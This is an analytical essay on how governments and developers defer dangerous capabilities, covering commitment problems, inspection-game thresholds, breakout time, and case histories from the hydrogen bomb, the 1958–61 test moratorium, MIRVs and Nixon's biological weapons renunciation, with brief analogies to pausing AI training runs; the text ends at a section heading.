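# Deferring dangerous capabilities: how governments and developers pause, and what makes a pause credible and verifiable

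## What it means to defer a dangerous capability, and why rivals doubt it

On 7 April 1978 President Jimmy Carter deferred production of the neutron bomb, a nuclear warhead that kills more by radiation than by blast. In his *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President* (1978), he told the Defense Department to keep modernising the missile warhead and the 8-inch artillery weapon that could take the new components, so that the United States could still add them later.

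To defer a dangerous capability is to put off testing, producing, training, deploying or releasing it while keeping the option to do so later. Governments have deferred nuclear tests and warheads, biologists have postponed experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous, and AI companies have delayed training or releasing models. A party that defers usually wants to avoid some danger or political damage now without falling behind if a rival goes ahead. Rivals doubt the deferral mainly because they can see that the party has kept the option to go ahead later.

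### Deferral, cancellation, renunciation and ban

A government that cancels a programme makes no promise about the future, but it stops paying to preserve the ability to restart, and the teams eventually disperse. Renunciation is a declared decision to give up a capability for good. A ban is a rule, in a treaty or statute, that forbids an activity to everyone it covers. A moratorium is a declared halt to a class of activity, such as nuclear tests, for a stated or open period. Most moratoria are deferrals. The categories can overlap. A deferral that nobody ever ends amounts to a renunciation, and a ban with an expiry date works much like a deferral.

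The stage at which a party stops matters a lot, because it can still carry out every earlier stage. The usual order is research, testing, production, and deployment. A government that stops before testing has designs it cannot fully trust, but if it stops only before deployment, it may already have a large stockpile. For AI, the counterpart of testing is the training run, in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data. Almost no production stage follows, since copying a trained model costs little. A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally. Some developers defer part of deployment through a restricted release, giving the finished model only to selected users or blocking some of its abilities.

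Deferrals also differ in who makes them and on what terms. Carter's was unilateral, though he said that Soviet restraint would influence the final decision. In a reciprocal deferral, each side holds back for as long as the other does, without signed terms. A negotiated deferral has signed terms and often inspectors. A legislature or regulator can impose a deferral by law, which takes the decision away from the company or agency doing the work. This helps when a company is tempted to go ahead, but it does less to reassure a foreign rival, who has to trust the legislature not to change the law.

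### The commitment problem

Political scientists explain the rival's doubt with an argument they first developed to explain war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when both sides lose something in war and some settlement would leave both better off. One of his two main answers is that leaders have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. The other is the commitment problem, in which the two sides cannot reach a bargain they both prefer to fighting because at least one of them would have an incentive to break it.

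His simplest example is two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer living in peace to a gunfight. The obvious bargain is peace, but without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can credibly promise to keep it. Repeating the encounter does not help, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other may not live to retaliate.

The version closest to a deferral involves a state whose power is growing. State A would win a war with probability p₁ today and with a higher probability p₂ from the next period on. State B would pay a cost c to fight, and both sides discount the future by a factor δ between 0 and 1. B does better to attack at once when

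δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

which means, roughly, when B's coming decline is large compared with its cost of war. A would gladly promise to stay moderate after it has grown stronger, and B would gladly accept if it could believe the promise. Once A is stronger, though, nothing holds it to its word. Neither side in this model is greedy or misinformed. Fearon stresses that the distrust comes from the situation, so better acquaintance between the leaders would not remove it.

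A deferred capability raises much the same difficulty as A's growing strength. The party that defers makes a promise on behalf of a later government or board, which may face a crisis or find that production has become much cheaper. The rival has to plan for what those later people might do. It also faces the other of Fearon's two problems, because it may be unable to tell whether the halt is real today. Inspection can do much to solve that second problem. It helps with the commitment problem only indirectly, by reducing the head start a party could gain from resuming in secret.

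A commitment problem makes a deferral harder to sustain, but it does not mean that every pause must fail. How much harder depends on how much a head start is worth. In the gunslinger case, no peaceful bargain enforces itself if the advantage of striking first (the difference it makes to the odds of winning) exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Fearon doubted that this often happens. He noted that even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in striking first did not reason that one side would always want to attack. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages shrink the set of workable bargains. The all-or-nothing character of some weapons does not add a separate obstacle if Powell (2006) is right that disputes over indivisible stakes are also commitment problems.

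### Why costly steps persuade more than statements

Fearon also showed why announcements do so little to convince a rival. Suppose B can declare, without risk or expense, which interests it would fight for. B will say whatever leads A to demand least, regardless of its real intentions. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the declaration. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight; three days earlier, their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

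A signal is informative when sending it would hurt a bluffing party more than a sincere one. Fearon's examples, such as mobilising troops or signing alliances, show a willingness to fight. A party that wants to show restraint needs to take steps that would hurt a cheat. Any state can say that it has stopped making warheads, but one that dismantles its only production line gives up something that a cheat would need and an honest party would miss much less. Reputation is a partial exception, because Fearon allows that words can be credible between parties who deal with each other often enough, in similar enough circumstances, to have a record worth protecting.

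Steps that are hard to reverse address the commitment problem directly, because they change what a later government or board will be able to do. In Fearon's model, a rising state can have good reason to limit the sources of its own new strength, because doing so may avert an attack. But a party that makes it impossible to resume has renounced the capability rather than deferred it. A party that wants to keep the option and still have others believe in the halt has to leave resuming possible but make it slow, expensive or easy to notice.

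### When the chance of detection deters a breach

How good does the monitoring have to be? Analysts have worked on this question since the 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned early studies of what are now called inspection games; Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace how the field grew from there. The basic calculation, which Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, sets out for arms control treaties, is short. Give compliance a value of zero. A party that breaches in secret gains G if nobody catches it and loses L if somebody catches it in time, which happens with probability p. A breach is then worth, on average,

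(1 − p)G − pL

and this is negative, so that compliance pays better, when

p > G / (G + L).

If a party gains 4 from cheating undetected and loses 1 if caught, the chance of detection must exceed 4/5, or 0.8, to deter it, which is a lot to expect of any inspectorate. If the loss rises to 4, the threshold falls to 4/8, or 0.5. With inspectors who catch 60% of breaches, cheating yields an average gain of 1.0 in the first case and an average loss of 0.8 in the second, entirely because the consequences of being caught are more severe.

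Fred Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had already argued, without the algebra, that the risk of detection deters only a violator who expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. The next year he asked, "After detection—what?", and Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, examined how well his answers had aged. Iklé distinguished punitive responses from restorative ones, in which the injured side goes back to the arms it would have had without the agreement. He thought restoration was a weak deterrent and described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the formula, breaking even means that L is zero and the threshold is 1, so even certain detection leaves the cheat no worse off than compliance would.

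Restoration can still deter a party that values the agreement, because that party loses the benefits when the agreement collapses, even without further punishment. It fails to deter mainly parties that gained little from the agreement.

Deterrence also requires the injured side to respond. If it acts on only half of the breaches it detects, and the cheat keeps its gain in the other half, the number to compare with the threshold is p times one half. Inspectors who catch 80% of breaches would then fail to deter even where the threshold is 0.5, because only 40% of breaches would meet a response. Iklé expected such failures to respond, because an injured government may have other policies that it does not want to endanger over an evasion that has already succeeded. Roberts found in 2001 that enforcement had improved in some respects. Standing bodies existed to handle complaints, and one American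 negotiator credited sanctions with influencing North Korea. But he also found that states showed little interest in enforcement when a violation did not affect their own security.

The value of p is easy to overstate as well. A cheat picks the route where detection is least likely, so, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, a monitoring system is only about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared sites and 30% at hidden ones, p is closer to 0.3. (This leaves aside cheats who spread small violations over several routes.)

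False alarms have the opposite effect because they make compliance less rewarding. Suppose that a false accusation lowers an honest party's payoff by 1 and that inspectors make one a fifth of the time. Compliance is then worth −0.2, and with G and L both at 4 the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.525. If false alarms also harm the inspector, it would rather not inspect a party that it knows to be honest, and a party that expects no inspection has an incentive to cheat. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can solve this problem by making a credible commitment of its own, which means announcing its inspection policy beforehand in a way that others believe.

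Even where the condition holds, it describes only whether a party is tempted to breach. At a threshold of 0.5, nearly half of attempted breaches would still succeed. That may be tolerable for a fishing quota, but it is much less so for a capability that could decide a war, and a government facing such a capability may well want a higher p than deterrence alone requires.

### Whether the answer comes in time

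The loss L falls on a cheat only if somebody catches it "in time". Breakout means abandoning restraint, openly or in secret, to gain the deferred capability before others can answer, and breakout time is how long that takes. The condition is

detection delay + response delay < breakout time.

Suppose a breakout takes twelve months, monitors need five months to detect it, and the other side needs four more to respond. The response comes in month nine, with three months to spare. The response window, which runs from detection to the point when a response would come too late, is seven months. If better technology cuts breakout time to eight months, the window shrinks to three months and the same response comes a month late, even though the monitors detect the breakout just as quickly. Breakout time can fall during the deferral itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes this argument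 about a pause in AI development during which computing power keeps growing.

Practitioners use similar tests. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) counts an agreement as effectively verifiable only if, among other things, remedies can reverse the damage of a violation soon enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, uses a looser rule. Its glossary, as quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, says that the time to detection should roughly match the time a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon components. A system that only just met this standard would leave almost no time to respond. At the other extreme, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI agreements monitored in nearly real time, under which a cheat would have perhaps a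 few hours to complete the decisive step.

Not every capability has such a deadline. Avenhaus also considers violations whose value grows each day they go undetected. In those cases, faster detection helps even without a deadline.

A government with a tested design and a working factory can respond to a rival's breakout much faster than one that has to start again, which is a legitimate reason to continue work during a deferral. But the same factory also shortens the government's own breakout time, and a rival may be unable to tell from outside which purpose the work serves.

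### Five questions for any deferral

Whether a particular deferral could satisfy these conditions depends on facts that five questions bring out:

1. What did the party put off, and at which stage?
2. What work continued in the meantime, and how much did it shorten the way back?
3. What would end the deferral: a date, a rival's conduct, a technical finding, or simply a change of mind?
4. Who could check that the halt was real, and how quickly?
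5. What would a breach have cost, and who was ready to impose that cost?

Carter's April 1978 statement is clear on the first two points but vague on the third, where it mentions only Soviet "restraint". It names no inspector and no penalty.

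## Postponing nuclear and missile tests, 1949–1970

Almost thirty years before Carter deferred the neutron bomb, two American physicists proposed deferring the hydrogen bomb, which nobody yet knew how to build. Other countries could have checked this deferral without sending inspectors. An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to start the fusion of hydrogen isotopes, and its designers can make it more powerful by adding more deuterium, a cheap isotope.

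### The hydrogen bomb pledge of 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. An American aircraft collected radioactive debris over the Pacific a few days later, and President Harry Truman announced the test on 23 September. In response, several physicists and officials urged a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, consulted its scientific advisers. On 30 October those advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), recommended against the programme.

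Some of the committee's technical reasoning bears directly on verification. Members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. But they knew of no experiment short of a full test that would show whether a design worked, and they thought designers might need many tests. If they were right, no country could rely on a hydrogen bomb without first setting off explosions that would be very hard to hide.

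Six of the eight members present, including the chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. "We believe a super bomb should never be produced," they wrote. But at the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, Oppenheimer described a softer position. He testified that members had told the commission that theirs could not be "an unqualified and permanent opposition", according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

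The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, attached a separate opinion. They also condemned the weapon on ethical grounds, but they wanted the President to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop or build it. Even without control machinery, they thought it "highly probable" that other countries could detect an advanced programme when it led to a test. They added that the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate if a country broke the pledge.

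Much related work would have continued. The committee recommended producing more fissile material, putting more effort into tactical atomic weapons, and building new reactors. The reactors could make, among other things, tritium, the isotope that designers expected to need to ignite a hydrogen bomb. Most members asked the commission to understand that the reactors were not a step towards the Super, but Soviet analysts would have had no way to verify this.

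In a memorandum to Truman, published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commission likewise said it believed the United States would be able to detect the first Soviet test of this type. It also warned that the Russians could probably develop a bomb about as quickly as the Americans.

A test gives late warning, however, because the rival already has a working device by then. American planners in 1952 expected about 18 months to pass between a successful test and the first weapons in the stockpile, so the other side would have roughly that long to respond. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam reported the decisive American design idea in March 1951, and the first full test came almost 20 months later, with a device far too heavy to use as a weapon. If the United States had done no work before its rival's test, it might therefore have obtained a weapon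 well after its rival did. Fermi and Rabi's proposal thus depended on their point about the existing atomic stockpile.

### Why nobody put the pledge to Truman

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reviewed the decision in The New York Review of Books in May 1982. He found that nobody had presented the Fermi–Rabi idea to Truman as a choice. The committee's members obeyed an order of secrecy, while supporters of a crash programme lobbied the Pentagon, Congress and the White House. Bundy found no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate.

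Truman appointed Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Atomic Energy Commission chairman David Lilienthal to advise him. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and to James Conant, another signer of the majority opinion, but could not see why American restraint would lead the Soviet Union to hold back too. Bundy thought neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason to expect it. A pledge that each side could monitor would have answered part of Acheson's objection, but Bundy saw no evidence that Acheson ever studied one.

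On 31 January 1950 the three officials took their recommendation to Truman in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. According to the account Bundy cites, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When everyone nodded, he said that in that case the United States had no choice.

Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the two options he had, which were to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb or to abstain alone. But Bundy was interested in a third option that nobody offered, a ban on any thermonuclear explosion large enough to put debris into the international atmosphere. Under such a ban, laboratories could have continued theoretical work, and each side could have monitored the other with the methods that had detected the Soviet test of 1949.

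The physicist Herbert York later compared the two countries' tests. According to Bundy, York concluded that even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, they would have had time to match the Soviet programme, with a far larger atomic stockpile to protect them meanwhile. Bundy accepted this on technical grounds but not as a guide to what a president could have done, because a leader who had held back alone and then faced an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered severe political damage.

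Stalin might well have refused, as Bundy acknowledged. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and that nothing would have dissuaded them from continuing. This is strong evidence against the majority's hope that the Soviets would follow an American example. It is weaker evidence against Fermi and Rabi's proposal, because the Americans could have detected a Soviet test that broke the pledge and responded to it. But it does suggest that the Soviets were unlikely to accept the pledge.

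### The attempt to postpone the Mike test

A second chance came in 1952, shortly before the first full test. Acheson had set up a panel of consultants to think about long-term arms control. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list among the panel's members Oppenheimer, Allen Dulles of the CIA, and Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the Second World War. Bundy was its secretary. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) recounts how the panel, contrary to Acheson's expectations, tried to prevent the coming test, code-named Mike, and to obtain a ban on all thermonuclear testing.

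In a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy*, the panel argued that a successful American test would prove to Soviet scientists that the weapon could be built and give them an urgent reason to build it. Debris from the explosion might also offer clues to its design. The United States and its allies had more large cities and other targets suited to such a weapon than the Soviet bloc did, so they stood to lose if both sides acquired it. The Americans had a long lead in atomic bombs and could safely wait while they explored a mutual test ban, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory.

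Paul Nitze, who headed policy planning at the State Department, argued against a test ban. He expected the Soviet Union to use a ban to catch up in the laboratory and then break it by testing. He also doubted that monitoring from outside the Soviet Union would always work, and he was sure that Moscow would refuse inspectors if that monitoring failed. His first point is hard to dismiss, because research that continues under a test ban shortens the time a party needs to break out, and the side that is behind usually gains more from that research.

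The panel's proposal failed mainly because it came too late. The Teller–Ulam design had persuaded many former doubters that the bomb would work, and some of those who had opposed it in 1949 had left government. A 1952 letter in the U.S. State Department's records reflects the official mood, describing a Soviet lead of even about a hundred deliverable thermonuclear weapons as potentially "disastrous". In October, Acheson and Defense Secretary Robert Lovett dismissed the proposal, which Truman never saw, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it.

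Truman did want a much shorter delay, because the test date fell four days before the presidential election in Washington time and he hoped to keep the test out of the campaign. Galison and Bernstein write that even this failed because advisers at the Atomic Energy Commission concluded that a brief postponement would waste too much. Mike exploded on 1 November 1952, local time, with a force of about 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), and destroyed the island on which it stood. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device nine months later.

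### The Geneva monitoring network of 1958

Hydrogen bomb tests led to wide public demand for a halt. In March 1954, fallout from an American test at Bikini Atoll sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A month later, Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a "standstill" on testing. Officials sometimes saw proposals for a moratorium as propaganda. In the mid-1950s, a senior British diplomat suggested to an American colleague that they could propose one to Moscow with no risk that it would accept.

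On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. American officials were already studying whether the United States could accept a halt. A panel drawn from the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and the President's scientific advisers was due to report to the National Security Council on 3 April (Lay 1958, *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*).

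President Dwight Eisenhower wanted experts to settle how to monitor a ban before diplomats negotiated one. Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva that summer and designed a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. It would record sound and seismic waves and collect debris from the air. The scientists expected it to have a good chance of detecting explosions in the lower atmosphere down to about 1 kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's force.

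Underground explosions were harder to identify because they resemble earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outwards on every side, so each seismometer should first record a push, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. The experts thought their network could recognise about 90 per cent of the earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, partly by this difference. That would leave between 20 and 100 unexplained events a year on land, and inspectors would have to visit some of the sites.

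Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October 1958, when treaty talks were due to open. He would extend the halt year by year if the Soviet Union also refrained from testing and the two sides made progress on inspection. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. After that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing, although none of the Geneva stations were in place.

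### How the threshold rose

The experts had based their estimate of underground detection largely on one American explosion, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada in 1957. In October 1958, just before the moratorium, the United States set off several larger ones. Their signals were weaker than the experts had assumed, and distant stations had more trouble making out the first push. An American panel under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner concluded in 1959 that the Geneva network would perform only as well at about 20 kilotons as the experts had expected it to at 5.

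Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then described a way to muffle an explosion, later known as decoupling. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes its surroundings and sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less of the energy travels outwards. Latter and his colleagues calculated that this could reduce the signal by a factor of about 300, making a 300-kiloton explosion look like a 1-kiloton explosion in packed rock.

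Digging the cavity would be another matter. The volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, which means that the radius grows with its cube root. For salt at a depth of about a kilometre, later American estimates come to roughly

r = 25 × Y^(1/3) metres,

where Y is the yield in kilotons. A 5-kiloton test would need a cavity about 85 metres across. For 300 kilotons the figure is about 335 metres, and someone would have to remove and conceal nearly 20 million cubic metres of salt. The basic physics was sound, though. In 1966 American scientists set off 0.38 kilotons in a cavity left by an earlier explosion and recorded signals about 70 times weaker than a tightly packed bomb would have produced.

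Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans were using each new finding to escape from the Geneva agreement. They had some reason to, because several of the scientists who raised the problems also opposed a test ban. Latter, for example, had written a book with Teller about the opportunities that nuclear explosives offered. But the seismic data were real, and objecting to the motives of the people who presented them did not change that. Technical talks in late 1959 ended in open disagreement.

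In February 1960 the Americans proposed to ban underground tests only above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which they estimated to be about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted on condition that all parties also observe a moratorium on smaller tests, and Eisenhower agreed in principle. The two governments had not yet settled the length of that moratorium or the number of inspections when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May. The Paris summit that followed collapsed.

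### A halt that both sides could leave

The original American commitment had meanwhile expired. On 29 December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, and promised only to announce any decision to do so in advance. Weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. Khrushchev replied in January that the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. Both sides were then observing a halt with no end date and no inspectors.

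American officials had tried to estimate how a suspension would affect their weapons program. In an assessment that the U.S. State Department later published, they judged that heavy warheads were close to their best possible performance, but that light two-stage warheads, for weapons such as the submarine-launched Polaris missile, might still need significant improvements that only tests could provide. They also expected the weapons laboratories to deteriorate at a speed that would depend on how long the halt lasted and whether staff believed it was permanent. A government that makes its halt more convincing to the world therefore also gives its own scientists more reason to leave.

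When John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, his advisers reviewed how well the United States could detect nuclear tests from outside the country conducting them. In March, *Letter from Fisk to McCloy* put the chance of detecting an underwater explosion of 0.2 to 0.4 kilotons near the Soviet Union or China at 60 to 90 per cent. For years, other intelligence sources had also helped by indicating in advance where and when tests would take place. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy then asked a second panel, under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, to examine both detection and the state of American and Soviet warheads. The panel found no evidence that the Soviet Union had tested in secret but could not rule it out.

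The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume testing promptly. On 8 August 1961, Bundy pointed out in *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy* that the Panofsky panel's argument implied that a temporary delay would not be critical. The United States was already preparing for possible tests. According to the U.S. State Department's *August 1961* list of documents, Kennedy approved raising the limit on laboratory experiments to one ton on 7 August, and Bundy asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a standby test plan the next day. On 10 August, Kennedy announced that his negotiator would return to Geneva on 24 August, according to an editorial note to Bundy's *Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*.

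The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. By early November it had carried out more than fifty tests, including a 50-megaton bomb, the largest human-made explosion ever. A series of that size takes months to prepare, and Khrushchev had told his weapon scientists about it in July, while the test-ban talks were still in progress.

Both governments had kept the option to resume testing, but only the Soviet Union had prepared to do so quickly. The United States conducted a small underground test on 15 September 1961 but did not begin a major atmospheric series until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing.

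The Soviet Union's return to testing violated no treaty, because none existed, and Eisenhower had already said that the United States was free to test. But it did break the Soviet promise not to resume first. The Soviet Union defended itself by citing the Berlin crisis and the tests by France, which had begun testing in 1960 and had never joined the moratorium. Negotiators had spent three years arguing over muffled explosions because they worried about a secret underground test of a few kilotons. Those arguments had not prepared anyone for a country to resume testing publicly and mostly in the atmosphere.

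### Theory written during the moratorium

Iklé had foreseen much of the difficulty in "After Detection—What?", published in January 1961, eight months before the Soviet tests. He particularly doubted that world opinion would punish a violator, since many governments would prefer to look away or accept an excuse.

Events soon partly supported Iklé's argument. Leaders of the non-aligned countries opened a conference in Belgrade on the day the Soviet Union resumed testing, and their mild criticism angered Kennedy. The main penalty was that the United States resumed its own tests, a response Iklé called restoration. Because the Americans needed months to prepare, the Soviet Union kept a temporary advantage.

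The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin took a more hopeful view of informal restraint in their 1961 book, *Strategy and Arms Control*. They defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. This could include reciprocal restraint without a treaty. They also saw inspection as a service to the inspected party, which may need a way to prove its innocence.

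The moratorium partly supports both arguments. Three hostile or competing governments stopped testing for almost three years without signed terms. But the understanding lasted only while each preferred it to testing, and Khrushchev changed his mind. Schelling and Halperin thought each side's ability to resume testing could help an agreement last by making cheating less attractive. The slow American return to atmospheric testing in 1961 weakened that deterrent, and the Soviet Union's readiness to test helped it end the moratorium.

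### The treaty of 1963

Kennedy concluded that the United States should not accept another moratorium without inspection. He still wanted a ban, but the obstacle remained the number of visits to suspicious underground events. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three a year and the United States was asking for seven.

The negotiators avoided this problem by leaving out underground tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It forbids underground explosions only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. Governments could monitor the forbidden environments with their own remote sensors (known as national technical means), including aircraft and underwater microphones. The United States launched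 the first Vela satellites, which watched for explosions in space, a week after the treaty came into force that October. The treaty needed no inspectors, and it resembled the ban that Bundy thought Truman could have offered before the first hydrogen bomb test.

The treaty also allows any party to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs and the Senate, Kennedy promised four "safeguards": an active programme of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories, facilities ready for a prompt return to atmospheric testing, and better means of detecting violations. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

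These safeguards were a direct response to the Soviet Union's sudden resumption of testing in 1961. They made the ban on atmospheric tests a deferral for the United States, which stayed ready to resume them, and they gave the Soviet Union less to gain from another sudden resumption. Soviet planners could also see the safeguards as preparations for an American breakout. That seems to have caused little trouble, probably because any return to atmospheric testing would have been obvious at once and neither side needed it urgently.

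They did not need it because the most useful work had moved underground. The United States carried out about 700 more tests before it stopped in 1992. The treaty largely ended fallout from the three signatories' tests, but it delayed little of the work weapon designers wanted to do. Underground tests remained difficult for later moratoria to address.

### Multiple warheads and the last visible stage

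By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos in satellite photographs. A new American technology, the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), threatened to make that count much less informative because it let one missile attack several targets. After the main rocket burns out, a small manoeuvring stage called the "bus" releases a warhead, changes course slightly and releases another. The Minuteman III carried three warheads, and the submarine-launched Poseidon typically carried ten.

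From above, a silo holding a missile with three warheads looks much like a silo holding a missile with one, and production takes place out of sight inside factories. Flight tests are easier to observe because the bus carrying the warheads has to manoeuvre in space, where radars, ships and radio receivers outside the testing country can follow it. Once a country has completed its tests and started deployment, an outside observer can no longer tell with confidence which missiles carry multiple warheads.

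A country would also need many flights before it trusted such a system. If monitors have a probability q of recognising any one flight for what it is, and the chances are independent, they will recognise at least one of n flights with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If monitors have a 50 per cent chance of detecting each flight, they have about a 97 per cent chance of detecting at least one of five. This figure is too high because it assumes that each detection is independent, whereas a country that finds a way to disguise one flight can use it again. Even so, monitors get several chances to detect a test programme, some of them before the rival has a weapon it can rely on. A single hydrogen bomb test, by contrast, might be enough to show that the bomb works.

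On 16 August 1968, the United States began flight-testing both of its MIRV systems, missiles whose warheads can be aimed at separate targets. The Soviet Union was testing a missile that scattered three warheads, and American analysts disagreed over whether those warheads could be aimed separately. The Soviet Union did not test a true MIRV until 1973.

Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican from Massachusetts, saw that time was short and in 1969 introduced a resolution calling on both countries to suspend MIRV flight tests. The version that the Senate passed in April 1970, by 72 votes to 6, was broader. It urged President Richard Nixon to propose that both countries immediately suspend further deployment of all offensive and defensive strategic nuclear weapons. Each country would verify the suspension by its own means or by other forms of inspection. The resolution did not bind Nixon, and the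 Pentagon went ahead with its schedule.

Negotiators in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks took up MIRVs in Vienna that spring. The American delegation offered to ban testing and deployment but not production, and insisted on inspectors at missile sites. The Soviet delegation offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, and refused inspectors.

Each offer favored the side that made it, and the other side could reasonably see it as a way to gain a head start while appearing to show restraint. By 1970 the United States had flown enough tests to be confident in its design. Under the American plan, it could have stockpiled tested warheads and buses while the Soviet Union could not finish developing any. The Soviet plan would have let Soviet engineers catch up in flight testing while the United States could not deploy its missiles. It would also have relied on a production ban that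 nobody could check from outside.

The American demand for inspectors is harder to explain, because monitors could have watched for a halt in flight tests from outside the other country. Some members of the American delegation thought the demand unnecessary, and critics suspected that officials had included it so that Moscow would refuse. Its defenders could answer that the United States had already tested, and that Soviet leaders might one day deploy a system after very few flights. That argument would have been much weaker two years earlier, before either side had tested such a system.

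The Air Force deployed the first Minuteman III missiles in June 1970, while the talks continued, and in August the Americans dropped the MIRV ban from their proposals. Soviet missiles with multiple warheads entered service in the mid-1970s. They were larger than the American ones, and some could carry up to ten warheads, so American planners feared for their own silos. Henry Kissinger, who had managed the issue as Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

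When the two governments negotiated limits on these missiles later in the decade, they still could not count the warheads inside a silo. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, they agreed to count every missile as carrying multiple warheads if its type had ever been flight-tested with them.

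## Biological weapons and risky biology experiments: renunciation and pauses since 1969

Nobody outside a laboratory can see what its staff are growing, whereas radar can follow a missile test from outside the testing country. The tanks that produce vaccines can also produce biological weapons, and a state that destroys its stock of germs can grow more. In 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. The treaty that followed had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a very large scale. Since then, biologists have also paused some of their own experiments, mostly without inspectors.

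### Why Nixon acted alone

After a review of more than six months, Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would renounce all biological warfare and confine its biological research to defence. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he called the consequences of these weapons "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable".

The United States also had little use for biological weapons. William Safire, Nixon's speechwriter, recalled Nixon saying that if anyone attacked the country with germs, it would respond with nuclear weapons. Under the secret order of the same day, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the armed forces kept chemical weapons to retaliate in kind but kept no biological weapons for that purpose.

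A book review in Issues in Science and Technology, *Biological warfare*, suggests another motive. American planners feared that poorer countries would acquire biological weapons as a cheap way to counter the American nuclear arsenal. By giving them up, Nixon could suggest that they had little military value, although secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. He also faced criticism over the use of herbicides in Vietnam. According to the U.S. State Department, the announcement was meant to help persuade the Senate to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

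None of these reasons depended on what the Soviet Union did. If Nixon had made the renunciation conditional on a Soviet promise that he could not check, he would have kept weapons he did not want while he waited for it. He told Americans that the intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes, so an enemy without such restraint would not take them by surprise.

The government then took steps that would have hampered it if it had planned to cheat. It destroyed its stocks in the early 1970s and gave part of its main biological weapons laboratory, Fort Detrick in Maryland, to cancer researchers. But Nixon's order still allowed research into the offensive uses of germs where defence required it, and an outsider could hardly tell such research from weapons work. Some CIA employees also disobeyed. In 1975 Senate investigators learned that they had kept about 11 grams of shellfish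 poison, although Nixon had extended the renunciation to toxins in 1970.

### A treaty without inspectors

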